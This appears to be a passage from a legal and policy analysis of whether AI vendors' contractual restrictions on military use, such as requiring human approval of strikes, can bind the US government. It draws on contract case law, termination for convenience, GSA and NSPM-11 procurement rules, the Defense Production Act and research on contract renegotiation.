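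The judgment in *Mobil Oil* did not override the statute Congress had used to delay the drilling. The Supreme Court did not decide how the sovereign acts doctrine would have applied. The trial court had rejected that defence, and the government did not press it before the justices. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most contract claims against the United States, then affirmed judgments for both companies, which had each paid about $78 million. Other offshore leaseholders recovered what they had paid for their leases in *Amber Resources Co. v. U.S.*, also a Federal Circuit case.

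Another company with similar lease terms lost in Century Exploration v. United States (2014). It had bought a lease in the Gulf of Mexico before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. After the spill, the Interior Department changed how companies had to estimate their worst possible discharge, which made the lease more expensive to keep. The Federal Circuit held that the department had acted under the offshore leasing statute, and the company bore the risk because it had agreed to accept certain new requirements under that statute.

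An AI contract could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it locks in the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 but also accepts "future policies on the safe and effective use of AI". If the department issued a policy that replaced human approval with automated checks, it could argue that this was a policy on safe use and that the vendor had agreed to it. The contract should accept only future policies that add to the restriction.

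### The President's launch policy

Hughes Communications' contract with NASA is even closer to a directive on weapons, because it tied NASA's duties to a presidential policy. In December 1985 NASA agreed to use its best efforts to launch ten Hughes satellites on the space shuttle. Seven weeks later Challenger exploded. In August 1986 President Reagan announced that NASA would stop launching commercial satellites, apart from a few special categories, and NASA dropped Hughes from its schedule.

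The contract in the Federal Circuit case *Hughes Communications Galaxy, Inc. v. U.S.* (1993) referred to policy in two places. Article XV required NASA to provide launches only "to the extent consistent with" American law and "published policy". In Article IV, NASA promised launches in accordance with a specific policy that Reagan had approved on 6 August 1982. Under that policy, once NASA had scheduled a satellite, it would use its best efforts to keep to the schedule.

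The trial court ruled for the government. It read Article XV as making the contract subject to new policies and held that the President's decision was a valid sovereign act. The Federal Circuit reversed. It summarized its reasons in *American Satellite Company v. the United States* (1993), which it decided the same day about an almost identical contract. The dated reference in Article IV prevailed because it was more specific than the general words of Article XV. Unless the government could prove some other defence, NASA had to bear the cost of the changed policy.

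The sovereign acts defence failed because of what NASA had agreed to, so the court did not have to find that Reagan had acted to escape the contract. In Winstar, Souter later cited the decision as one in which the contract had allocated the risk of a policy change to the government.

Hughes did not get its shuttle launches. It launched some satellites on more expensive rockets and recovered about $102.7 million towards the extra cost. The Federal Circuit upheld the award in *Hughes Communications Galaxy, Inc. v. United States* (2001).

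Hughes had sought more in damages, arguing that NASA could have launched all ten satellites if it had followed a 1984 policy, announced at a congressional hearing, that gave commercial satellites priority over NASA's research missions. The court based damages on only five, noting that the contract named the 1982 policy and did not mention the 1984 one. A vendor whose contract locks in the text of Directive 3000.09 should likewise expect a court to disregard any guidance, testimony or speech that the contract does not list.

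### A construction site after 11 September

The government won an important sovereign acts case, *Conner Bros. Construction Company, Inc. v. Pete Geren* (2008), in the Federal Circuit. Conner was building a headquarters for an Army Ranger regiment at Fort Benning, Georgia. On 11 September 2001 the regiment's commander ordered everyone not essential to the mission to leave the Rangers' compound. Other contractors soon returned to the base, but Conner had to stay away for 41 days while the Rangers secretly prepared to deploy to Afghanistan. The army gave Conner extra time to finish but refused to pay $137,744 for the delay.

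Conner argued that an order that shut out one builder could not be public and general. The court held that the number of contractors affected was not decisive. The order also excluded journalists, ordinary civilians and others who had no contract with the army, and its purpose was to protect the deployment. The army saved no money and had not changed its mind about the building. The court contrasted this with "change of heart" cases, in which an agency ends a contract because it no longer likes the deal. The government had lost one such case after the Forest Service terminated a timber contract because it feared environmental damage.

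The court also rejected the idea that a national security purpose is enough on its own. The commander plainly had good reasons, and nobody disputed his authority. The court said it had to decide whether the contractor or taxpayers at large should bear the cost of an action that was in the public interest.

The army had promised that the buildings would be "unoccupied and vacant" during construction, but the Rangers moved into one of them. Conner argued that by making this promise, the army had accepted the risk of an emergency. This was the one argument that might have succeeded, but the court refused to consider it because Conner had not raised it earlier. An AI vendor can avoid relying on such an inference by stating that its restriction applies during hostilities and national emergencies.

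Even a genuine sovereign act does not excuse every related failure. *Government's Sovereign Acts Defense Lands with a Thud*, from the government-contracting publisher PubKGroup, describes a dispute with a contractor hired to demolish old targets on a range that the government kept closing for missile tests. The contract appeals board accepted that the closures might have been public acts, but the government had also failed to give the contractor the notice of closures that the contract required. A duty to notify an AI vendor of policy changes could therefore survive even if a court excused the change itself.

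### Which policies bind, and who can agree to them

These defences matter only if the vendor first proves that the policy is part of the contract. In Northrop Grumman v. United States (2008), the Federal Circuit required language that leaves no doubt about which document the parties mean or whether they are making it part of the contract. In St. Christopher Associates v. United States (2008), a landlord with a federally insured mortgage argued that a housing department handbook was part of its agreement with the department. The court disagreed because the agreement did not explicitly include the handbook.

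OpenAI's sentence beginning "Per DoD Directive 3000.09" passes the first half of this test but may fail the second. A promise to comply with named sections of the dated version of the directive, "which form part of this agreement", would easily pass both.

The vendor must also deal with someone who has the power to make the promise. An employee who merely appears to have authority can bind a private company, but generally cannot bind the US government. In 1947 the Supreme Court ruled that a federal insurer did not have to pay for a ruined wheat crop, even though its local agent had accepted the crop for coverage, because the published regulations excluded it. The farmers had not known about the exclusion, but the Court expected anyone who deals with the government to find out the limits of an official's authority.

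Contracting officers can buy software, but it is less certain that they can promise how commanders will use force. The Supreme Court held in 1908 that authority to surrender a governmental power must be clear. The agencies in Winstar had that authority, at least for a promise to pay, because a statute let the deposit insurer "guarantee" buyers against losses from a merger. A vendor should look for similar authority in the statute under which the department buys AI, and ask the Secretary or deputy secretary to approve the restriction in writing.

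The department's authority is easier to establish if the parties write the restriction as a limit on the license, like a cap on the number of users. An agency needs no special authority to buy fewer rights than it could have, so a department could buy a license to use a model for every purpose except choosing and attacking targets without a person's approval.

Officials can also disagree about who speaks for a department. American Satellite made a second agreement with NASA in 1988, in which NASA agreed to reconsider launching the company's satellite if it received government authorization. An assistant secretary of defense wrote to NASA that the satellite had national security implications and that NASA was "authorized" to treat it accordingly. Two other defense officials then told NASA that the matter was still under review, and months later an under secretary sent a letter that could support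 either side. The appeals court sent the dispute back because it could not tell from the letters alone whether the Pentagon had given authorization. A vendor that needs a department's consent or certification should name the official who can give it.

### Would a court enforce a freezing clause?

Howard and Versweyveld argue that even an explicit freezing clause might be unenforceable against the United States. They are probably right about a clause that tried to stop a new statute from operating. Besides Stone, they cite one case in which a brewery could not use its charter to escape later regulation, and two in which the Court let state legislatures alter existing private contracts. All these decisions protect a legislature's freedom to change the law.

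The decisions do not settle whether a government must pay when it breaks its own promise as a customer. They concern the Contracts Clause and state laws that companies and individuals wanted the courts to disregard. By contrast, a vendor that asked for damages would leave the new law in place.

Howard and Versweyveld's reading of Winstar is less convincing. They say the justices made it "very clear" that freezing clauses "should be assumed to not be valid", and quote Scalia's point that governments do not ordinarily agree to curtail their powers. But Scalia was describing a presumption, and he found that the thrifts had overcome it. They also quote Souter's remark that a contract to adjust the risk of new legislation does not strip the government of its sovereignty, but he gave this as a reason to enforce such contracts.

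They draw a similar conclusion from Conner, where the Federal Circuit called the sovereign acts doctrine an inherent part of every government contract. They argue that a clause freezing the law would contradict that term. But the court took the point from its 1993 Hughes decision, in which the company defeated the sovereign acts defence by relying on the wording of its contract. Conner also confirms that the government cannot use the defence if it has assumed the risk. The doctrine is better understood as a default that the parties can change. Souter quoted an earlier ruling that the government may agree to take "responsibility for specific sovereign acts".

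Mobil Oil also complicates their claim that references to applicable law always follow the law as it changes. Breyer read "all other applicable statutes and regulations" as covering only existing law, because the Mobil leases dealt with future rules separately. That reasoning does not help OpenAI, though, because its contract puts a date on one directive but leaves "Department policy" undated in the sentence about human control. A court using Breyer's method could easily conclude that the parties would have dated the policy too if they had meant to fix it at a particular date.

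A vendor can realistically aim for a clause that leaves Congress and the President free to act but makes the government responsible if their acts lead it to break the restriction. Winstar, Mobil Oil and Hughes support such a clause. None shows that a court would order a military unit to keep asking for human approval, and the courts that hear most federal contract claims can seldom issue such orders.

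### A statute, a directive and an order

Suppose a contract forbids units to use the vendor's model to engage any target unless a person has approved that engagement, even if the law later allows engagement without approval. The department then revises Directive 3000.09 to make human judgment optional. A unit stops asking for approval, and the vendor sues.

The sovereign acts defence should fail here, because the revision doesn't prevent the department from keeping its promise. An embargo stopped the silk from moving, but a directive that makes approval optional still lets an officer approve each strike, so the unit chose to break the promise. The unmistakability doctrine should not be an obstacle either, since the text is explicit and the department can run its other weapons as it likes.

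The government would have a better case if the revised directive ordered every unit to remove approval steps from every weapon, because a unit could not then both obey the directive and keep the promise. The department would argue that the order was public and general, since it covered weapons that had nothing to do with the vendor. The vendor could answer that the department wrote both the contract and the directive, and had simply changed its mind. If that answer failed, the words "whatever later law permits" might not help the vendor either, because the directive requires the removal rather than just permitting it. The clause should read "permits or requires" and add that the department bears the risk of a change in law.

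If Congress passed a new statute forbidding agencies to honour vendors' restrictions, the department would have to obey, but it would probably still be liable for breach of contract. In a footnote to his Winstar opinion, Souter wrote that the government could not cancel a contract by passing a statute that made a whole class of its contracts unenforceable and then pleading that statute as a sovereign act. Three other justices joined that part of the opinion.

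The government would be less likely to be held liable if the law had a broader purpose. Congress might require every American missile defence system to fire automatically once a missile came within a certain range, because a person would take too long to respond. Such a law would affect systems built by the military as well as those that used the vendor's model. A court could see any damage to the contract as incidental, as in Horowitz, and the vendor's claim would then depend on whether the contract had put the risk of such a law on the government.

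An order aimed at AI vendors is easier to challenge if it targets their contract rights. The Federal Circuit recounts in Conner that it has refused to treat laws that target contract rights as sovereign acts. One such law abolished the right of apartment owners to pay off their federally backed mortgages early, and another took back tax deductions that the government had promised to buyers of failing banks. A presidential order telling every agency to ignore the use restrictions in its existing AI contracts would look much like these laws.

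The President could instead order every AI developer, with or without a government contract, to supply an unrestricted model in an emergency. The government could then cite Yankee Atomic, a case described in Conner. An electric utility had paid the government to enrich uranium, and Congress later charged utilities for cleaning up the plants. Because the charge also fell on utilities that had bought the service from others and had no contract with the government, the court treated it as a general measure. A vendor might still separately dispute the President's legal power to issue such an order.

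The facts of Conner suggest a harder case for vendors. After a surprise attack, a commander might order units to use every available system at once, with no time for individual approvals. The order would serve an immediate military purpose, save the department no money, and apply to all weapons. A judge would be reluctant to call it an attempt to escape a software license. If the contract mentioned emergencies, the vendor could at least argue that the department had accepted this risk. Otherwise, the vendor would probably lose.

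A vendor that won on all these points would have a claim, but it might recover very little because it may have lost no money. The government can also avoid much of the argument by terminating the contract for convenience before breaking the restriction.

### The British and French rules

British judges have been more willing than American ones to rule that such promises are not binding at all. The leading case, Rederiaktiebolaget Amphitrite v. The King (1921), concerned a neutral Swedish ship in the First World War. British officials in Stockholm assured the ship's owners that it could leave Britain again if it arrived with approved cargo. The British let it leave after one voyage but detained it on the next, and the owners sold it and sued for their loss.

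Mr Justice Rowlatt rejected the claim. He held that a government cannot restrict its future executive action by contract, because it must decide what the community needs when the question arises. A minister who had promised human approval of every strike could use almost the same words to justify breaking that promise. But Rowlatt made an exception for commercial contracts, and a vendor would argue that a software license is one. The judge Alfred Denning later weakened the case further by saying that the officials had only stated an intention, so Rowlatt had not needed the wider rule to reject the claim.

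French law, by contrast, assumes that a public contract will have to change. A public authority may alter its contracts in the public interest without the contractor's consent, but it must pay compensation. In a 1910 case about the trams of Marseille, France's highest administrative court accepted that the local prefect could order the tram company to run more services, and that the company could claim compensation if this upset the contract's financial balance.

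A related doctrine, fait du prince ("act of the prince"), applies when the authority that signed a contract uses its other public powers and makes the contract more expensive to perform. If the contractor could not have foreseen the measure, the authority must normally compensate it for the whole loss. If a different public body took the measure, the contractor usually has to rely on narrower rules.

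These French rules protect the contractor's finances. For an AI vendor, they therefore have the same weakness as an economic equilibrium clause if the ministry drops the requirement of human approval.

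## Powers the government keeps as a customer

A department can often get rid of a use restriction it dislikes without changing Directive 3000.09 or any other rule. It can end the contract, let it expire, or insist on different terms in the next one. In an emergency, the president may also be able to compel the vendor to supply its model.

### Termination for convenience

The US government can end nearly every ordinary procurement contract at any time, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. This power, called termination for convenience, grew out of wartime buying, when the army needed to stop paying for munitions once the fighting ended. It now also applies to software. The contractor has no matching right to end the contract.

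When the government backs out of a contract, it does not owe the seller its lost profit, as a private customer generally would. Agencies usually buy AI software on the standard terms for commercial products. Under those terms, a terminated contractor receives a share of the price proportional to the work it has done, plus reasonable charges resulting from the termination. Under a different clause, for goods made specially for the government, the contractor receives its costs and a fair profit on finished work.

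Suppose a department buys a two-year subscription to a model for $40 million and terminates after nine months. The vendor gets $15 million for those nine months and perhaps $1 million for winding down, but not the $25 million for the remaining 15 months. If serving the department for those 15 months would have cost $10 million, the vendor loses $15 million in profit. The department already owed the payment for the first nine months, so terminating costs it only $1 million.

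But termination also ends the department's license. The department cannot cancel the restriction and keep the model, so the power is most useful when another supplier is ready. The Pentagon has been adding suppliers. It announced agreements with eight AI companies in May 2026 for work on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on Trump's June memorandum.

Courts put one limit on termination for convenience. In Torncello v. United States (1982), the Navy had promised a company its pest-control work at naval housing near San Diego, then gave the work to the Navy's own public works department, which charged less. The Navy had known about the lower price before it signed. The Court of Claims refused to treat this as a termination for convenience. Some of the judges thought the government could use the power only if circumstances had changed since signing, because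 otherwise its promise would not bind it to anything.

The Federal Circuit narrowed that rule in Krygoski Construction v. United States (1996). The Army Corps of Engineers had hired Krygoski to demolish an abandoned airfield and missile site. When the buildings turned out to contain far more asbestos than expected, the Corps ended the contract and held a new competition. The court upheld the termination, reading Torncello to apply only when the government signs a contract it never means to honour. In other cases, the contractor has to prove bad faith or an abuse of discretion. Judges presume that officials act honestly, and they usually require clear and convincing evidence of an intent to harm the contractor.

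An AI vendor would rarely meet that standard by showing that the department wanted a contract without a use restriction, because preferring different terms is not bad faith. It would have a stronger case if emails showed that officials accepted the restriction only to get the model installed and always planned to ignore it.

Leaving the termination clause out of an ordinary contract does not remove the government's power to terminate it. In G.L. Christian & Associates v. United States (1963), the Army had cancelled a contract to build 2,000 homes at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The contract had no termination clause, and the builder sued for its expected profits. The Court of Claims read the clause into the contract because procurement regulations required it.

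The administration has proposed changes to those regulations, including new rules on contract terminations, according to Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations*. The changes should not alter contracts already signed, because the government's own lawyers routinely use static references. A procurement contract normally cites each standard clause with the month and year of its version.

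### Changes and renewals

Many government contracts let the contracting officer order changes without the contractor's agreement. The contractor must carry out the change and can then claim a higher price. But the usual clause covers what the contractor delivers and where, such as the specifications of a vehicle or the place of delivery. It probably doesn't let an officer cancel a promise that the department made. The standard terms for commercial products require both sides to agree to any change in writing, so a vendor that sells on those terms is fairly safe from an officer removing a restriction without its consent.

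The vendor has less protection if the two sides disagree about what the restriction means. As Tillipman explains, a contractor in a dispute with the government must typically keep performing the contract and seek relief later, and the relief is usually money. If a unit uses the model in a way the vendor believes the contract forbids, the vendor may have to keep the service running while it disputes the use.

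The department's least expensive way out of a use restriction is to wait for the contract to expire. Agencies commonly buy for one year, with options for further years that only the agency may exercise. If the agency lets an option lapse, it owes nothing and generally does not have to give a reason. If it exercises the option, the vendor must serve another year on the existing terms, including the restriction.

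Some deals do not commit the government to buy anything. In October 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA) expanded an agreement that gives federal agencies 40% off usage charges for Anthropic's Claude models (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). The agreement has no minimum purchase, so an agency that dislikes Anthropic's terms can stop ordering.

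### Other transaction agreements

The Pentagon often buys prototypes through other transaction agreements, which fall outside the ordinary procurement rules. Anthropic's July 2025 deal was one. Tillipman notes that the statute governing contract disputes does not apply to these agreements. Termination rights, dispute procedures and remedies exist only if the parties negotiate them.

A vendor can therefore ask for terms that an ordinary contract would not allow. The agreement might require the department to give six months' notice before terminating, or to pay an agreed sum, and it might let the vendor leave if the department stops requiring human approval. If the agreement does not mention termination for convenience, the Christian decision is a weak basis for adding it, because the court relied on regulations that do not govern these agreements. A contracting officer also cannot order changes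 unless the agreement provides for them.

An other transaction agreement does much less to limit the government's discretion over renewal. If the department held a competition for the prototype and the prototype succeeds, the department may award the same company a production deal without another competition, but it is not required to. A company hoping for the larger deal has a strong reason to compromise on restrictions.

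The department can also use this freedom to ask for more than the ordinary rules would give it, such as a right to keep using a model for a year after termination. The agreement also may not cover every way users get access to the model. Tillipman reports that Claude was also running on classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System. In arrangements like that, the restriction may appear only in a commercial contract between the AI developer and the contractor.

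### The order to use "any lawful use" terms

Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, requires the department to use "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It separately directs the under secretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.

The demand about models is broader than the demand about contracts. Tillipman reads it as covering a vendor's technical safeguards as well as its contract terms. This is the natural reading, because a filter that blocks lawful targeting work limits a lawful application just as a contract term does. Tillipman also points out that OpenAI's published terms leave open which prevails if OpenAI's safeguards block something that "all lawful purposes" would permit.

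The 180-day period is ambiguous. The order covers any contract "through which AI services are procured within 180 days". Most readers take this as a deadline of 8 July for adding the language, but it could also mean that the order applies to contracts the department signed during that period. It is unconfirmed whether the under secretary finished adding the language by July.

The Pentagon is unlikely to accept a vendor's argument that the order does not apply to an other transaction agreement because such an agreement is not a procurement contract, though the argument has some technical merit. Tillipman says the memorandum put Anthropic's existing arrangements, including its other transaction agreement, in conflict with the new policy.

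Other provisions of the memorandum could weaken restrictions. It sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements that do not come from statute. Most of Directive 3000.09 is policy, so the board might claim authority to waive parts of it, along with any contractual restriction tied to them. The memorandum also tells program managers to build systems from replaceable components. A department that can swap models quickly loses less by terminating a contract.

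### GSA's clause for civilian agencies

GSA tried to do something similar for civilian agencies through a mandatory clause. An agency puts such a clause in every contract of a certain type, and it overrides the vendor's own terms.

GSA's March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, gave the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It also barred the system from refusing requests because of the maker's own policies, but it did not require the maker to retrain the model or alter its weights. The maker would therefore have had to switch off a filter that blocked certain requests, but it could argue that it need not change a model trained to refuse them.

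The clause took precedence over any vendor policy or commercial agreement that conflicted with it. A restriction that appeared only in a company's online usage policy would therefore have lost its effect as soon as an agency placed an order.

Even this draft let the parties negotiate a restriction. Its final paragraph allowed them to revise the license in an individual order, so an agency could have promised not to use a model for surveillance. But they could not revise the paragraph on performance. That paragraph contained a dynamic reference that worked against the vendor, because it required contractors to implement new directives from the White House budget office "to the maximum extent possible" if the government asked.

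Companies objected, and GSA published a narrower draft on 17 June. In the official notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA asked for comments before deciding whether to adopt the clause. The new license was "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*. GSA also dropped the rule against refusals, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

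The June license could work as a use restriction. If an order describes the work as translating and summarizing documents, the agency has no license to use the model for anything else, even without an explicit prohibition. But this protection depends on how narrowly the order describes the work, and an order "to support the agency's missions" would license almost everything the agency does.

The June draft also added two protections, missing from the March draft, for contractors in a dispute over what GSA calls "unbiased AI principles". According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), an agency would have to give the contractor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before it could terminate for cause and charge the contractor for removing the system.

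GSA issued the final clause in late September, effective 19 October, as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its published regulations before it formally changes them. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause is essentially policy until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulations. Will does not mention a return to the March license among the changes, but does not quote the final license either.

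One change favors the government. The June draft let an agency suspend use of a model until the vendor fixed a performance problem, but the final clause lets it suspend use "at any time". An agency that pays by usage can therefore cut off a vendor's revenue without terminating the contract or giving a reason.

The final clause still overrides conflicting terms of service, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). According to Will, contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts at their discretion. Wiley reports that GSA planned to include it in a 6 November update of its main purchasing schedule. Changing a commercial contract normally requires the vendor's consent, but a company that refuses a schedule update risks losing its place on the schedule.

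Stakeholders were mostly relieved by the clause. But *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the duty to prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" left officials some room to "force the hand of a vendor". A duty about factual answers would be hard to use to remove a ban on surveillance or weapons work. The bigger risk for a vendor is that GSA, which changed its position on the license within about three months, could change it again as easily.

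### What NSPM-11 requires

Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others that use national security systems. Section 2(c) covers control of a system after the government has come to rely on it. The memorandum does not contain the words "any lawful use".

Under that section, agencies must ensure that no company is able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" any AI that national security staff depend on for their missions. The words "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" come straight after "materially modify" and may qualify only that verb. A vendor could then update a model with permission but could never hold the power to disable it. If the words qualify the whole list, the government could also approve a vendor's power to block certain uses.

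The White House's fact sheet supports the more lenient reading. In its summary, no entity can "disable, degrade, or modify" a system "without prior approval". That wording applies the approval condition to all three verbs and omits the phrase "prevent use of". In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written with Horowitz, the former NSA official Vinh Nguyen reads the section the same way and describes the result as a ban on "kill switches". The fact sheet may show what officials meant, but it cannot change the memorandum's text.

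The difference matters a great deal to OpenAI, which says its Pentagon deployment is cloud-only and that it controls the safeguards. The strict reading would require the department to take this control away, while the lenient reading would let it approve the safeguards and leave them in place. However, officials who can give approval can presumably also withdraw it.

Section 3(b) requires agencies to terminate contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the policies in section 2, even if the company is only a subcontractor.

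Published summaries make this sound broader or more definite than it is:

| Source | Which companies lose their contracts | Difference from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's commentary | Those that "repeatedly limit government use of their technology" | Section 2 does not list limits on use as such |
| Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) | Those with a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy | Omits "repeatedly", and replaces the policies in section 2 with administration policy in general |

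A vendor that has negotiated one use restriction can reasonably argue that section 3(b) does not apply, because one restriction is hard to call a repeated pattern. Section 2 also requires AI systems to be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and human approval of strikes serves that aim. However, the vendor could not rely on the memorandum in court, because it gives outsiders no enforceable rights. The agency head decides whether a pattern exists. Section 3(b) is also directed at companies, so a company's conduct elsewhere could lead an agency to end a contract that contains no restriction.

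The section mentions termination for default as well as for convenience. Default is worse for a contractor, which may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement. But a contractor defaults by failing to do what it promised, and a vendor that relies on a restriction the department signed has not done that. If a court finds a default termination unjustified, the standard clauses convert it to a termination for convenience, and the vendor receives the modest payment described above.

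Agency heads may grant exceptions where a relationship is necessary for national security, for example because of "operational imperatives". Each exception lasts at most a year, and the agency head must report it in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The section does not rule out a second exception when the first expires. It calls for risk mitigation and closer oversight but does not require the company to give up its restriction in return. An agency that depended on a restricted model could use the year to find a replacement.

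### The Defense Production Act

A vendor that does not need the revenue can respond to all of these powers by declining to sell. The Defense Production Act might take that choice away. The Washington Post reported that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude. According to Tillipman's account, the report did not name a statute. The Defense Production Act is the obvious candidate.

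Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950. Title I lets the president require a company to accept orders that he considers necessary for national defense and to fill them before its other orders. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. A person who wilfully disobeys can face a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison, and the government can ask a court for an injunction. Most of the act expires unless Congress periodically renews it, so the government would have to show that the power was in force on the day of the order.

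The Pentagon routinely uses priority orders, usually to move its purchases up a manufacturer's queue. An order for more computing time on a model a company already sells would fit this pattern well. Lawyers disagree about whether the government could also demand the model without its restrictions, and the answer may depend on where the restriction is.

If the use restriction is only in the contract, the government wants the same product on different terms. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". A vendor could argue that a usage policy it applies to every customer is such a term. The government could answer that the phrase covers matters like price and credit, and that otherwise any company could escape the Defense Production Act by writing an objection to military use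 into its standard terms. The vendor's argument is reasonable, but it is much weaker if the vendor has already waived the policy for another customer.

If the restriction is in the model itself, the government is asking for more, because the company might have to retrain the model to remove refusals it learned in training. The Commerce rules also let suppliers reject orders for products they do not supply, and a vendor would call the retrained model a new product. The government could reply that AI companies adapt models for customers all the time. The Pentagon's draft amendment asking OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates" shows that the Pentagon already thinks it can order such changes, although OpenAI says it rejected that language.

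During the Vietnam War, the government used the Defense Production Act to buy the herbicide Agent Orange from chemical companies, and the military prescribed the formula. This suggests that the act can cover a product made to military specifications. But the precedent is only partial, because Agent Orange combined two herbicides that manufacturers already made, and nobody had to remove a safeguard from an existing product.

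A vendor that obeys a government order may still have to bear the resulting legal costs. Veterans sued the manufacturers of Agent Orange over illnesses they blamed on the herbicide, and the manufacturers settled for $180 million. Two of them asked the government to reimburse their costs, but the Supreme Court refused in Hercules v. United States (1996) because the contracts did not contain a promise to indemnify the companies and the Court would not infer one. The Court also held that the Defense Production Act, which protects a company from some claims that arise when it obeys an order, did not entitle the manufacturers to reimbursement.

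People also disagree more broadly about how much Congress meant to allow. The allocation power is wide, since the president may use it "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. But the original act also had a separate title for requisitioning property, which Congress let lapse in 1953. That title would have had little purpose if the allocation power already let a president take whatever he wanted on any terms. Judges have also been wary of reading general statutes as granting drastic powers over industry. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the steel mills during the Korean War.

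An AI company might also argue that an order to rewrite its model's refusals compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, but this argument is more speculative. A court could easily see a targeting model as a tool rather than speech, and a judge asked to rule in wartime may be reluctant to delay a military order while the case is argued. The government has a stronger case for continued access to a model the forces already use than for a new model without the old one's refusals.

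### Which powers a contract can limit

A vendor can remove some of these powers from the contract and attach a cost to others.

| Power | Can the contract waive it? | Can the contract put a price on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Termination for convenience | In an ordinary contract, only with special approval to depart from the regulations; in an other transaction agreement, yes | In an ordinary contract, mostly limited to the standard formula; in an other transaction agreement, yes |
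| Ordered changes | Yes, and standard commercial terms already require the vendor's consent | Yes, through a price adjustment |
| Declining to renew | The government can commit to a longer term if it has the legal authority and the money | Yes, through a cancellation charge in some multi-year contracts |
| Mandatory clauses | Only if the clause or an authorized official allows it | The vendor can charge more for broader rights |
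| Defense Production Act orders | No | Only in part |

The best opportunity is a termination payment in an other transaction agreement. In the earlier example, the vendor lost $15 million in profit when the department terminated after nine months. The parties could agree that the department will pay the vendor's lost profit, up to $15 million, if it terminates within 90 days after the vendor refuses its request to drop a restriction. Terminating would then cost the department up to $16 million instead of $1 million. NSPM-11 might still require the department to terminate, but the department would still owe the payment.

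Any compensation promised to the vendor needs a cap, because the Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not provided. An open-ended promise to cover a vendor's losses would usually violate the Act, and the Supreme Court relied partly on this rule in Hercules when it refused to infer a promise to indemnify the contractor. Some multi-year contracts already cap the cancellation charge the government pays if it does not fund the later years.

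A contracting officer cannot waive the president's powers under the Defense Production Act, but the contract can make those powers harder to use against a restriction. The department could acknowledge in the contract that the restriction is one of the vendor's regularly established terms of sale, and the vendor could cite this if it later rejected a priority order. The acknowledgment would not bind the president, and it would do little to help the vendor if the vendor had sold the same model to someone else without the restriction.

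## Renegotiation under political pressure

A government that can end a contract cheaply may be able to win better terms just by threatening to end it. Oil and mining companies have faced such threats for generations. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon explained why their bargaining position tends to weaken over time, a pattern he called the "obsolescing bargain".

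### Why states reopen deals

Suppose a company is considering building a copper mine for $1 billion. Once open, the mine would earn $200 million a year more than it costs to run. The company could invest elsewhere, so the state has to leave it an attractive share, say $150 million a year. Five years later the mine is open and nobody can move it. If the state now demands $190 million a year, the company will probably pay, because it still keeps $10 million and would keep nothing if it closed the mine.

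Once an investor has sunk money into a project, the state can push for new terms, and it often does so for political reasons. When copper prices rise, a tax rate that once attracted investors starts to look too generous. A new government can reopen a deal without admitting a mistake, because its predecessor signed it. A state also has less to fear from the first investor leaving if it has trained its own engineers or has another company ready to run the mine.

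States hold back from renegotiating when they still need something from the company, such as money for an expansion or access to foreign buyers. New technology can protect a company in the same way. *Testing the Bargaining Hypothesis in the Manufacturing Sector in Developing Countries* (Kobrin 1987) found that American manufacturers did not suffer the steady loss of bargaining power that Vernon saw in mining and oil. A factory that relies on its parent company for new designs is worth much less to a state that seizes it. An AI model is more like such a factory than a mine in this respect.

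### How often states and companies renegotiate

The best-known figures on renegotiation come from Guasch's 2004 World Bank study, *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions*. It covers more than 1,000 contracts that Latin American and Caribbean governments awarded to private operators of services such as water, roads and electricity, mostly in the 1990s. Guasch counted a contract as renegotiated only if the parties made a significant change that the contract had not provided for.

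About 30% of the contracts met that test. The share was about 10% in electricity, 55% in transport and 74% in water. On average, the parties renegotiated 2.2 years after the award, although many of the contracts were supposed to last decades.

Companies asked for 61% of these renegotiations, governments asked for 26%, and the two sides acted jointly in the rest. If those proportions hold across the whole sample, governments alone reopened about 8% of contracts, fewer than one would expect from Vernon's theory. But a government that has handed over its water supply also depends on the company, because it cannot interrupt service while it looks for another operator. Some companies seem to have bid low to win and then asked for more. Consumers paid higher prices after 62% of the renegotiations, and the company got more time to make promised investments in 69%. A defense department that depends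 on one AI model could be in the same position as those governments.

*Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America* (Guasch, Laffont and Straub, 2007) separately examines renegotiations begun by governments, using a sample of 307 water and transport contracts. Economic shocks and the political cycle affected these renegotiations differently from those begun by companies. The overall 30% figure combines both kinds, and only those begun by governments, the smaller group, resemble what happened to Anthropic.

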